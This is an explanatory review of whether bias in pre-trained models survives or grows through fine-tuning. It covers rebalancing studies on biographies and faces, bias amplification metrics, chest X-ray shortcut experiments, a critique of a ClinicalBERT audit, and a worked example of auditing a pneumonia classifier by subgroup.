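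The result supports Steed and colleagues' explanation for why rebalancing failed. If biographies of male and female surgeons use different words, a classifier can still treat them differently when there are equal numbers of each. The result also shows that a developer can reduce the bias of a pre-trained model by changing only the fine-tuning data. However, the experiments don't support the abstract's claim that even slight changes to how often words occur together have a significant effect on a pre-trained model. Rebalancing had almost no effect, and the successful method deleted dozens of words throughout the dataset.

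### Correcting image models with small changes to the data

The case is stronger for images. Wang and Russakovsky first trained a model to tell men from women using the CelebA faces, so it was bound to carry information about gender. For comparison, they trained three other models to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,024 faces to recognise 11 other attributes, one at a time, and measured the difference in false positive rate between women and men.

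For seven of the 11 attributes, starting from the gender model produced no larger a gap than starting from the most biased comparison model. The gap was larger for the other four: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

Wang and Russakovsky found that the pre-trained model mattered more when the fine-tuning data tied the attribute closely to one gender, and when gender was easier to detect than the attribute. To measure which was easier to detect, they trained a model on faces where gender and the attribute always coincided, then tested it on faces where they didn't to see which one it had learned. Both effects were statistically significant, but the analysis had only 22 data points and the estimates were imprecise.

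The amount of data mattered too. The experiments used from 16 to about 130,000 fine-tuning images. For earrings, the gender model and its comparison model had about the same gap when fine-tuned on roughly 512 images or more. For bags under the eyes, which are harder to see and more strongly tied to gender, this took about 4,096 images.

More fine-tuning data did not always reduce inherited bias. One test used photographs of everyday scenes in which the objects strongly predicted the gender of the person shown. Increasing the number of fine-tuning pictures from 1,000 to 10,000 widened the difference between models with different pre-training. The researchers suspect that the link to gender was so useful for predictions on these pictures that fine-tuning did not remove it. A large dataset may therefore remove an inherited bias only if relying on that bias doesn't improve the model's predictions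 on the dataset.

Wang and Russakovsky then tried to correct the bias by changing the mix of faces in the fine-tuning data. In their data for bags under the eyes, women made up 20% of the people with the attribute. MoCo, a model pre-trained on unlabelled photographs, was the most accurate on this task but also the most biased, with many more false positives for men. To raise the share of women, they first swapped in different images and then gave more weight to some of the existing ones. They kept the share in the test data at 20%.

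| Women's share of faces with the attribute | New images: AUC | New images: gap | Reweighting: AUC | Reweighting: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.892 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.886 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

Raising the share from 20% to 30% with new images nearly halved the gap without lowering AUC. Reweighting needs no new images but worked less well. With only 128 fine-tuning images, the mix had to change more to reduce the gap.

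Wang and Russakovsky also experimented with objects that look different around the world. A model trained only on images of soap in pump bottles, for example, may fail to recognise a bar of soap. They fine-tuned models on 128 images, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection of pictures of household objects, and the rest from a collection dominated by richer countries. On Dollar Street objects, a model pre-trained on ImageNet scored 8.4%, while one pre-trained on GeoDE, a more geographically diverse collection, scored 13.1%. When they raised the Dollar Street share of the fine-tuning images to 20%, the ImageNet model scored 21.7%.

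So replacing about 13 images did more than replacing the entire pre-training dataset. All these scores are low, though, especially given that an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top five. The experiment also does not show how well the GeoDE model would have done with the better fine-tuning data.

The same approach was less reliable with faces. In 12 tests, Wang and Russakovsky pre-trained a model on one version of a category, such as blond hair, and measured how well it later recognised another, such as brown hair. Raising the second version from 10% to 30% of the positive examples made up for its absence from pre-training in six of the 12 tests with 128 images and in eight with 1,024.

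### Why rebalancing worked for faces but not for biographies

Both teams changed the proportion of women among the examples with a given label, but only Wang and Russakovsky's classifiers improved much. Steed and colleagues had far more fine-tuning data, so a shortage of data cannot explain their smaller improvement. The number of layers trained is also unlikely to explain it, because Wang and Russakovsky trained all of them and Steed and colleagues appear to have done the same.

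A more likely reason is that Wang and Russakovsky kept only attributes that look much the same on men and women. A model can then learn to recognise bags under the eyes from the eyes alone once gender stops being a useful clue. But men and women in the same occupation may have different specialities or describe their work in different terms, and including equal numbers of each would not remove those differences from their biographies. The success of deleting gendered words fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it by running the same intervention on matched image and text tasks.

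If this is right, rebalancing should work best when what the model has to recognise looks the same in every group. It should work less well when that appearance varies between groups, or when many other details reveal which group someone belongs to.

### The disagreement with Salman and colleagues

Salman and colleagues found that bias could survive fine-tuning on balanced data. Wang and Russakovsky think this is probably because the team froze most of the model's layers. That explanation fits the yellow-square experiment, where full fine-tuning on balanced data removed the bias, but not the age and gender experiment, where some bias remained after the same treatment. The age and gender experiment used 10,000 faces, more than twice the number at which Wang and Russakovsky's models converged on their slowest attribute.

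The difference may come from what the models had learned before fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues' models had already learned to use gender to judge age, the shortcut that fine-tuning on the same task was supposed to remove. Wang and Russakovsky's gender model could recognise men and women, but it had not been trained to connect gender with bags under the eyes.

The two teams were also measuring different things. When Wang and Russakovsky raised the share of women from 20% to 40%, they removed much of a link that was present in the fine-tuning data. The smaller gap shows that the data affect the total bias, but not that the inherited part had gone. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned on balanced faces, which contained no such link, so any extra bias compared with a model pre-trained on balanced faces must have been inherited. Both results can therefore be right. A developer can often reduce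 the gap by changing the fine-tuning data, even if the pre-trained model's tendency remains and the new data only offset it.

### Newer language models

Steed and colleagues used a version of RoBERTa with 125 million weights, while the models in most recent studies have billions. Their study is also open to the criticism that Sivakumar and colleagues made of earlier work, because it compared pronoun probabilities before fine-tuning with error rates afterwards. When Steed and colleagues repeated the pronoun test after fine-tuning, the new scores followed the share of women in the fine-tuning data, and the earlier scores had no detectable effect. This only partly answers the criticism, because a model that has just learned to classify biographies may no longer give reliable probabilities for pronouns.

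The studies also differ in the type of fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues used biographies labelled by occupation, which bear directly on the gap they measured and so could overwrite a bias that general instruction tuning leaves in place. Yahia and colleagues studied instruction tuning and relied on sentence probabilities, partly because early versions of their models could not reliably answer questions. Their results are therefore weak evidence about error rates in a classifier trained for one job.

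Some biases barely appear before fine-tuning but still depend on the pre-trained model. Itzhak and colleagues studied several biases, including the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the pre-trained models OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03 on one version of the test. After instruction tuning, each on a different dataset, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets, most models built on OLMo still leaned one way and most built on T5 the other. Comparing only the scores before and after tuning would therefore overstate the role of the fine-tuning data.

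Itzhak and colleagues compared the models' answers scenario by scenario and found that models sharing a fine-tuning dataset were significantly more alike than chance would predict, though the pre-trained model had a larger effect.

The pre-trained model may also determine how much the fine-tuning data can change its biases. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* compared BanglaBERT, which specialises in Bengali, with a multilingual model. After fine-tuning on various datasets, fewer of the models built on BanglaBERT were consistently biased towards particular genders, religions or nationalities than of those built on the multilingual model. The study interprets this to mean that fine-tuning can reshape a specialised model more easily.

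Even when fine-tuning clearly changes a bias, the reason may not be visible in the data. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed the language model OLMo 3 through three stages of training after pre-training: instruction tuning, training on preferred answers, and training on tasks that a computer can check. At each stage, they had the model write stories about people in 15 occupations without specifying their gender, 9,600 stories in all.

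Each stage made the main character more likely to be a woman. The odds were 2.31 times those of the pre-trained model after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after the next stage and 3.14 times after the last. If half the characters had been women at the start, the share would have risen to about 70%, 73% and 76%. Part of the first increase may come from the prompts, because the pre-trained model continued a first-person text while the later versions received an instruction. The differences between occupations remained very large. If half the artists in the stories were women, 89% of the secretaries and 0.6% of the carpenters would be women.

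When the prompt did specify gender, the later training affected stories about men and women differently. Stories about men became clearly more varied in content at every stage. Stories about women became slightly more varied after instruction tuning, but after the later stages they were not significantly more varied than at the start.

Gadhia and colleagues then searched the roughly 2.1 million examples used for instruction tuning. Words referring to women were only 7.7% more common than words referring to men, too small a difference to explain the shift. The examples that mentioned the 15 occupations mostly described men, so a developer who checked them in advance would probably have expected the model to move in the opposite direction.

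## The view that training amplifies bias beyond the data

A model can be more biased than the data it learned from. Suppose men make up 60% of the patients labeled as having pneumonia in a fine-tuning dataset, but 70% of the patients the fine-tuned model flags as having it. The amplification is the model's figure minus the data's, which here is 10 percentage points.

### Two ways to measure amplification

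Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced this measure for models that describe photographs. They studied two, both built on pre-trained image networks. One named the activity in a picture and the person doing it, and the other listed the objects in a picture and the gender of the person with them. For each activity or object, they calculated

men's share = pictures with men ÷ (pictures with men + pictures with women),

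first from the training labels and then from the model's predictions on new pictures. Amplification is the rise in the share of whichever gender was in the majority in training.

Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training labels and 84% in the predictions. The average rise was 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities and 3.6 across 66 objects. Where one gender already had at least 70% of the training pictures, the average rise was 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 for objects. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, so some large increases account for much of the average.

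*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) describes several faults in this formula, including that it ignores the size of the groups. Men were 71% of the people in the object pictures but only 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so women appeared with ovens more than their overall share would predict. The formula still treated ovens as a male object because the men's share was above half. When the model exaggerated the link between women and ovens by predicting even fewer men with ovens, the formula gave a score of −10 points, as if bias had fallen.

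The formula also counts only groups with more than an equal share of a label, so it can miss growing bias against the others. And it doesn't show which prediction went wrong. Men's share of the keyboard pictures rose from 70% to 83% because the model made errors in guessing gender. It predicted a man in 78% of the pictures that really had a keyboard, when the true figure was 70%. It actually predicted keyboards too rarely for men, in 0.20% of the pictures of men, when the true figure was 0.32%.

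Wang and Russakovsky's directional version keeps the two kinds of error apart. For each group a and label t, it calculates

Δ = P(model predicts t | group a) − P(t is the true label | group a).

If t is more common in group a than overall, a positive Δ means amplification. If t is less common in group a, a negative Δ means amplification, so the formula reverses the sign. The score is the average over all groups and labels. A companion score fixes the label and checks the predicted group, but most diagnostic models don't predict a patient's sex or race, so only the first score is needed for them. *DPA* (2024) keeps the distinction between the two scores but estimates each link by training a separate predictor.

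For example, a hospital might have 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with pneumonia labels for 120 men and 80 women. The model flags 140 men and 60 women. Men's share of pneumonia cases rises from 60% in the labels to 70% in the predictions, so the original formula gives 10 points. In the directional version, Δ is 14% − 12% = 2 points for men and 6% − 8% = −2 points for women. Reversing the sign for women and averaging gives 2 points. Because the two formulas give different scores for the same predictions, amplification scores from different studies are comparable only if they used the same formula.

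The decision threshold can matter even more. The object model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, when the true share was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold so that the model predicted men as often as they occurred in the data. Average amplification on the test pictures, measured by the original formula, fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. A more elaborate correction by Zhao and colleagues, which adjusts all the predictions together to keep gender ratios near those in training, reduced it only to 2.1 points. Most of the measured amplification in the object pictures therefore came from the default threshold, which a developer could change without retraining.

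A model can score zero and still be unfair. For example, it would score zero if it exactly reproduced labels that missed more disease in women than in men.

### Relying on the easiest cue

A model can amplify bias simply because its yes-or-no predictions leave out its uncertainty. Suppose 100 X-rays of men and 100 of women are too unclear to diagnose, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women have pneumonia. If the model can recognise sex, its most accurate guess is "pneumonia" for every man and "no pneumonia" for every woman. Men's share of the positive cases rises from 60% in the labels to 100% in the predictions, even though the model's probabilities of 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women are correct. If the X-rays were clear, the model could diagnose them without using sex.

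This suggests that amplification should depend on whether the group or the diagnosis is easier to recognise. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, using small pictures of clothing, animals and everyday objects. They split the original categories at random into a positive and a negative class, then created two artificial groups by inverting the colours of some pictures. They controlled how strongly group was correlated with class by changing the share of pictures inverted in each class.

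The networks did not amplify bias when group and class were unrelated. With a partial link they consistently did, and the effect generally grew with the strength of the link until the link was nearly perfect, since a perfect link leaves no room for amplification. Networks amplified the bias heavily early in training when the group was easier to recognise than the class, but started out less biased than the data when the class was easier. The later CelebA experiments on fine-tuning fit this pattern, as pre-training mattered more when gender was easier to detect than the attribute.

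Bias amplification followed a V-shaped curve as network size increased. It was highest in small networks, which Hall and colleagues suspect could extract only the easy cue. It fell in medium-sized networks and rose again in the largest, perhaps because those could use group and class features together to make more confident predictions. Weight decay produced a similar curve. Amplification was lowest at nearly three times the weight decay that maximised accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may get more amplification than necessary.

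Hall and colleagues did not start from pre-trained models, so their curves may not carry over to fine-tuning. But some evidence suggests that fine-tuning, too, amplifies a bias only when the data contains a relevant link. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) fine-tuned language models on maths problems as a control in an experiment on planting stereotypes. After six passes through the data, the bias scores reported for two models had risen by at most 2.5 points, and some had fallen.

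### One model for several groups

Gaps in accuracy can grow even when group and label are unrelated. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, compared a model trained on two equally large groups with separate models trained on each group. Suppose the separate models are right for 95% of men and 90% of women, and the shared model is right for 95% of men and 85% of women. The shared model doubles the gap from 5 points to 10, so the amplification factor is 2. This factor is based on accuracy and Zhao and colleagues' formula on shares of the predictions, so a model can show one kind of amplification without the other.

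In one test, Bell and Sagun combined an easy problem (telling flowers from aquatic mammals) and a hard one (telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores) into a single yes-or-no task. The network learned the easy group first. It eventually classified every training picture correctly, but remained less accurate on new pictures from the hard group. Bell and Sagun also found larger accuracy gaps than expected from separate models for each group. The gaps appeared between racial groups when a network estimated age from faces, and between richer and poorer households when it recognised objects in the home.

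It is hard to predict which group will suffer. Bell and Sagun found almost no relationship between how different the classes looked in the raw data and how well a network told them apart. A developer who only inspects the dataset could therefore miss the problem.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, worked out when sharing widens a gap in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each person in their theory has d features, drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution whose spread can differ between two groups. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, and the weights and the noise can also differ by group. The model is a weighted sum too, fitted by ridge regression, which minimises

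average squared error + λ × (sum of the squared weights).

A larger λ keeps the weights smaller. If R₁ and R₂ are the two groups' average squared errors on new people, measured against the noise-free answer, the amplification is

|R₂ − R₁| for the shared model ÷ |R₂ − R₁| for the separate models,

and sharing widens the gap if this is above 1.

A single feature is enough to show how that can happen. Take two equally large groups, where the feature has a variance of 2 in group 1 and 1 in group 2, and the correct weights are 1 and 0. With unlimited data and no penalty, separate models find both weights exactly and make no errors. A shared model has to choose one weight w, and training minimises

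½ × 2(w − 1)² + ½ × (w − 0)².

The minimum is at w = 2/3. Group 1's error is then 2 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.22 and group 2's is (2/3)² ≈ 0.44. Each group supplied half the data, but the weight settles closer to group 1's because a wrong weight produces more error where the feature varies more.

With limited data, noise in the training labels also matters, so the full theory splits each group's error into a systematic part and a part due to noise. To vary the model's size, Subramonian and colleagues use a random matrix to turn the d features into m new ones, then fit m weights. They let d, m and the number of training examples n grow without limit in fixed proportions. In that limit, the average errors follow equations that a computer can solve, and the solutions closely matched simulations.

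The equations reproduce Bell and Sagun's main finding, that a shared model can widen the gap even when the groups are the same size and there are no spurious correlations. If there are more features than examples, amplification peaks when the number of weights, m, equals the number of examples, n. In experiments with three features for every four examples, models with more weights than examples usually amplified the gap, and more so as the penalty λ shrank. Models with fewer weights than examples usually narrowed it. A strong penalty brought the ratio back to about 1 in both cases. Stopping training early should work much like a strong penalty, which would explain why training time affects amplification.

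Training one shared model instead of a separate model for each group narrows the gap in error between the groups when they differ only in how noisy their labels are. If the noise levels are 0.05 and 0.25, the noise part of the error in separate models is 0.025V and 0.125V, a gap of 0.1V, where V is a constant that depends on the features and the size of the model. A shared model learns from both groups' labels, so both sources of noise affect the two groups equally and the gap almost vanishes. Subramonian and colleagues confirmed this with a neural network trained on red and green handwritten digits, after flipping 5% of the red labels and 25% of the green ones.

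The theory doesn't cover pre-training, but it resembles frozen-feature fine-tuning, which also fits a weighted sum to fixed features. It predicts especially strong amplification when a model has many weights and the number of features is close to the number of examples. A hospital that fits Rad-DINO's 768 features to about 768 patients with little or no penalty might therefore be at particular risk. This is an extrapolation, because real image features aren't Gaussian and a diagnosis is usually a yes-or-no label. Full fine-tuning departs even further from the theory's assumptions.

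### Chest X-rays with a built-in shortcut

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, tested whether a diagnostic model would use an easy cue instead of signs of disease. They had X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure and trained networks to detect heart failure. For each experiment, they chose training patients so that heart failure coincided perfectly with one attribute. In the experiment on sex, for example, all the women had heart failure and none of the men did. Among the 111 test patients, heart failure was not linked to the attribute. Reversing the link in the test set would probably have hurt performance more.

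Training on the sex-skewed data gave an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for training on a similar number of patients without the skew. Jabbour and colleagues repeated the experiment with pneumonia in two large public datasets, where the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 and from 0.82 to 0.63. Skews in body mass index and race also significantly lowered the AUC for heart failure, although only about 1% of the patients in the race-skewed training set had the disease. A skew in pacemakers did not significantly lower it, even though a network could detect a pacemaker with an AUC of 0.97. Few patients had one, so the test may have missed an effect.

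These comparisons used different training patients, which could have affected the results. To rule this out, Jabbour and colleagues added a shortcut to the images by blurring X-rays of patients with heart failure at one strength and the rest at another. They started from a network pre-trained on chest X-rays and retrained every layer. When the two strengths were hard to tell apart, the AUC was 0.83, about the same as without a shortcut (0.82). It fell to 0.64 when the difference was moderately easy to detect and 0.59 when it was very easy. This is good evidence that how visible a cue is affects how much a network relies on it.

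The starting point and the choice of layers to train also mattered. The table gives results for networks fine-tuned on the skewed heart failure data. An AUC of 0.92 for sex means that a random woman had a higher heart failure score than a random man 92% of the time, so the network was mostly detecting sex.

| Pre-training, and layers fine-tuned | Sex skew: AUC for heart failure | Sex skew: AUC for sex | Age skew: AUC for heart failure | Age skew: AUC for age |
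|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all layers | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays, all layers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, last layer | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Chest X-rays, then pneumonia data without the skew, last layer | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The test set had 111 patients, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the last method beat the first for every attribute. Freezing the features limits how far a network can adapt to a shortcut in the fine-tuning data, but Salman and colleagues found that it also preserves bias from pre-training. Jabbour and colleagues saw signs of the same problem. When they strongly tied the pneumonia labels to the blur as well, most of the benefit disappeared for the two more visible shortcuts.

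These experiments support the proposed mechanism, but they cannot show amplification in Zhao and colleagues' sense, because the link in the training data was already perfect. They also don't show how much a network would rely on sex in a dataset where, say, 60% of the heart failure patients were women.

In *Transfer Learning Can Introduce Bias*, Salmani and Lewis compared two networks without planting a skew in the data. They fine-tuned the last three layers of an ImageNet model to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and trained the same type of network from scratch. Both were about 92% accurate. The gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups was 5.3 points in the fine-tuned model and 1.0 in the one trained from scratch. The gap between the sexes was 0.95 points in the fine-tuned model and 0.34 in the other. But the 6,400 images came from only 200 patients, and Salmani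 and Lewis do not mention keeping each patient's 32 images together in either the training set or the test set. If they did not, the network trained from scratch may have had small gaps because it had more freedom to memorise individual patients.

### The ClinicalBERT audit

The strongest claim that a clinical model creates its own bias concerns ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on hospital notes from the MIMIC-III database. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) took 98 sentences from the notes, hid a word in each, such as "agitated", "refused" or "requested", and varied the description of the patient, for example from "White male" to "Black female". Soetan measured how much each description changed the probability the model assigned to the hidden word, then checked whether the word was also more or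 less common in that racial group's notes.

Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 (65.6%) went in the opposite direction to the notes. For Black patients, 12 of 15 (80%) did. For example, "requested" appeared 8.5 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 4.5 times in White patients', yet the model gave it a lower probability when the patient was Black. Soetan concludes that the model generated most of the bias itself and that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

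The first difficulty is that amplification, as defined by Zhao and colleagues and by Wang and Russakovsky, means that a difference in the data has grown in the same direction. A reversal does not fit this definition, and the directional formula would count it as negative.

The word counts also look too small to support the percentages. The published rates for Black patients all correspond closely to whole numbers of occurrences in about 13,000 words, which would mean "agitated" appeared six times and "agreed" seven. By the same reasoning, "agitated" appeared once in Hispanic patients' notes and never in Asian patients'. The tables list 17 significant differences, not 32, and nine of them are contradictions for Black patients. Four of those nine involve "agitated" or "agreed", and all four would become agreements if each word had appeared one time fewer. The baseline is also inconsistent within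 the paper. "Compliance" is more common in Black patients' notes in the main table (7.7 against 5.2 per 10,000 words) and less common in the appendix (6.4 against 8.2).

Even with larger counts, it would be unclear what to compare the model with. Soetan took each patient's race from hospital records, but the model reads only the text, and a note may never mention race. Its associations with the phrase "Black male" would depend on the sentences that contain such phrases. Soetan acknowledges that these descriptions may be rare in the notes and that overall word frequencies ignore context. ClinicalBERT could also have inherited the associations from BERT's original training on general text. Running the same sentences through the original BERT would help test this, but the audit does not include that comparison.

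Wang and Russakovsky showed that whether a model amplifies bias can depend on the baseline. They had a BERT model fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about occupations, then compared the same predictions with three baselines. The amplification score was 0.137 when they assumed equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, 0.037 when they used word counts from Wikipedia, which is part of BERT's training text, and −0.125 when they used US employment statistics.

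The audit also measures word probabilities rather than clinical decisions. In Steed and colleagues' experiments, a similar measure in unmodified RoBERTa poorly predicted a fine-tuned classifier's gender gaps. A lower probability for "requested" doesn't show whether ClinicalBERT would make more mistakes for Black patients once fine-tuned to predict readmission or flag an infection.

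## How bias is measured in a clinical model

Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and wants to know whether it works as well for women as for men. The hospital has a test set of 2,000 men, 400 of whom have pneumonia, and 2,000 women, 200 of whom have it. These patients' X-rays were not used in training. The numbers are hypothetical, but researchers use the same steps to audit real models.

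### Choosing the subgroups

The hospital should list its subgroups before it sees any results, because anyone who searches through enough groups will find one where the model seems to perform badly just by chance. Dividing patients by sex, three age bands and four racial groups gives 24 combinations. Even if the model worked equally well for all of them, 24 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level would have a 71% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference.

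Comparing each of 24 groups with every other would take 276 tests. Sutariya and Petersen's (2025) *meval*, a statistical toolbox for audits, uses far fewer because it compares each group only with patients who differ from it on every attribute. For example, it would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. It then corrects for the number of tests, so with 24 tests the strongest result has to be significant at about the 0.2% level. The correction also makes real gaps harder to detect, so a short list of groups is better than a long one.

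An auditor can usually compare only the groups that somebody has recorded. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) looked for unrecorded groups by using software to sort 22,281 chest X-rays into 15 clusters. Their model's sensitivity for an enlarged heart ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded details, such as sex, race and other diagnoses, but from 10% to 98% across the clusters. The clusters reflected the angle of the X-ray or the presence of medical equipment more than demographics.

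That contrast is partly an artefact of a sorting that used the model's own predictions. Any cluster of images that the model scores highly will have high sensitivity and low specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the model correctly clears). The cluster with 98% sensitivity had a specificity of 2%. Clustering is therefore better for finding groups to investigate than for measuring how unfair a model is.

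### Comparing errors at one threshold

The hospital next sets a single threshold for all patients, because that is how doctors will use the model. Choosing the best threshold for each group would mean testing a model that nobody uses. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% across all patients.

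Suppose the hospital does the same, and the rate is 20% in each sex. The model misses 60 of the 400 men and 54 of the 200 women who have pneumonia, so the false negative rate is 15% for men and 27% for women.

The hospital also calculates the false omission rate, which is the share of patients cleared by the model who do have the disease. The model clears 1,340 men, of whom 60 have pneumonia (4.5%), and 1,494 women, of whom 54 have it (3.6%). Women do better on this measure, even though the model misses a larger share of their pneumonia cases, because the disease is half as common among the women in this test set. The false negative rate shows underdiagnosis, but the false omission rate matters more to a doctor deciding whether to trust a negative result.

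### Matching the groups

Part of the gap may come from differences between the patients. In this example the model finds pneumonia less often in older people, and most of the women with pneumonia are older.

| | Found, under 60 | Found, 60 and over | Found, all ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 270 of 300 (90%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| Women | 44 of 50 (88%) | 102 of 150 (68%) | 146 of 200 (73%) |

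Within each age band the gap is only 2 points. To get a single matched figure, the hospital draws patients at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until both sexes have the same mix of ages and diagnoses. For each sex, it might draw 300 people with pneumonia and 1,700 without it, with half of each group under 60. The false negative rates should then be about 20% for men and 22% for women. If the false positive rate is 20% at every age, the false omission rates become 4.2% for men and 4.6% for women, which reverses their earlier order.

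Glocker and colleagues matched racial groups on age and disease prevalence in two large collections of real chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For the label "no finding", where a false positive means missed disease, matching lowered the false positive rate for Black patients in CheXpert from 23% to 20%, the same as for White patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the rates were 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients before matching, and 21% and 20% afterwards. Matching did not close the gap for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In CheXpert, the model found 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients before matching, and 72% and 78% afterwards.

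A matched figure helps explain a gap but doesn't justify it, because the hospital's model still misses 27% of the women with pneumonia who actually come to the hospital. Matching can also mislead if some kinds of patient are less likely to be in the data. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), both a plain comparison of subgroups and the statistical alternatives may then be invalid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how patients came to be included.

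### Putting an interval on the gap

The last step is to estimate how far the gap could be due to chance. If the model finds a share p₁ of n₁ sick men and p₂ of n₂ sick women, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

This gives a margin of 7 points for the unmatched gap of 12 points, so the true gap is probably between 5 and 19 points. The matched gap of 2 points has a margin of about 8, so the true gap could be zero, or women could be 10 points worse off.

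Drawing the same patients repeatedly does not add evidence. The hospital has only 50 women under 60 with pneumonia, and each appears about three times in the matched set. Treating the copies as new patients makes the interval too narrow. Something like this may have happened in Glocker and colleagues' matched results. For "no finding" in CheXpert, the interval on the true positive rate for Black patients narrowed from 80–88% to 80–82% after matching, although resampling added no new X-rays.

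### Why small groups defeat audits

Suppose the model finds pneumonia in 40 of the 50 sick patients in some subgroup. Its sensitivity there is 80%, with a margin of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 points either way. The true figure could be as low as 69% or as high as 91%. Only patients with the disease count towards sensitivity, so if 10% of the subgroup has pneumonia, the hospital needs 500 people to get those 50. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

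Even with a very large comparison group whose sensitivity is 80%, the small group's sensitivity would have to be nearly 20 points lower for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

The simple formula also fails when a rate is at or near 0% or 100%. If the model finds 10 of 10 sick patients, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen use for rates like these, gives a range of 72% to 100%.

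Some groups are so small that a statistical test can detect only extreme differences. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives the example of a model that returns a negative result for half the population. In a subgroup of 10 people, at least 9 would need a negative result before the difference counted as significant. Eight would not be enough, because chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme too often.

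Small groups are common in practice. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two types of model within clinical subgroups, and only 57 of the 156 groups it could assess were large enough for the comparison. The largest estimated difference was in a group with high statistical uncertainty. Any ranking of groups by the size of their gaps can put an uncertain estimate at the top, because estimates for small groups vary most by chance.

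An audit that finds no significant gap may therefore be weak evidence that a model is fair. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that the printed result is the same whether the model is fair, the auditor tested the wrong features or the group was too small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting each group's size, its raw gap, an interval and the smallest gap the audit could have detected, and treating a group that is too small as unresolved. The auditor can then collect more data or merge similar groups, though merging can hide a problem that affects only one part of the merged group. If there is reason to suspect harm in a group too small to test, the same paper suggests looking at other evidence, such as which features the model uses.

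### When fairness measures disagree

Two reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, as the false negative and false omission rates did for the hospital. Bissoto and colleagues' results contain a real example. Their model detected an enlarged heart in 60% of Black patients' X-rays that showed one, compared with 43% for White patients. It also wrongly flagged 11% of Black patients' X-rays that showed no enlarged heart, compared with 6% for White patients. The model therefore served White patients worse when judged by missed cases, but Black patients worse when judged by false alarms. The AUC was almost the same for both groups (0.86 and 0.85). These results are what one would expect if the model simply gave Black patients higher scores.

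Accuracy is a particularly poor measure for comparing groups. A model that classified every skin lesion as harmless would be 99% accurate in a group where 1% of lesions were cancerous and 95% accurate where 5% were. Sutariya and Petersen fine-tuned a model to recognise malignant skin lesions and found significant differences in accuracy between subgroups but none in AUC. They think the differences mainly reflect how common cancer was in each group. They also warn against comparing groups by the usual measure of calibration error, which changes with group size even if the model's probabilities are equally reliable.

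Different measures of fairness can also favour different models. Suppose one model has an AUC of 0.90 for men and 0.80 for women, while another has 0.78 for both. The second has no gap between men and women, but it performs worse for both. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, therefore also compare models by their performance in the worst-served group, which favours the first model here. They suggest that this suits diagnosis, where helping one patient need not harm another. They consider the gap more relevant when patients compete for scarce resources, such as intensive-care beds.

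The choice of measure should depend on what happens after the model gives its answer. For software that decides who gets extra support after leaving hospital, Roy and colleagues would compare the rates of missed cases, because a high-risk patient who is missed goes home without help, while a false alarm mostly wastes resources. For sepsis alerts, they would compare missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms, because staff who get too many alarms start to ignore them.

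### When the labels are wrong

All these measures compare the model's predictions with the labels in the test set. If those labels leave out cases of disease in one group, and the model has learned from labels with the same fault, the audit can miss underdiagnosis altogether.

Suppose 200 women have pneumonia but radiologists recorded it in only 160. The model finds 144 of those 160 and none of the other 40. The measured false negative rate is 10%, but the true rate is 28%. If the labels for men are correct and the model misses 10% of the men with pneumonia, the measured gap is zero and the real gap is 18 points. A better model that also found the other 40 women would look worse in this audit because they would count as false alarms.

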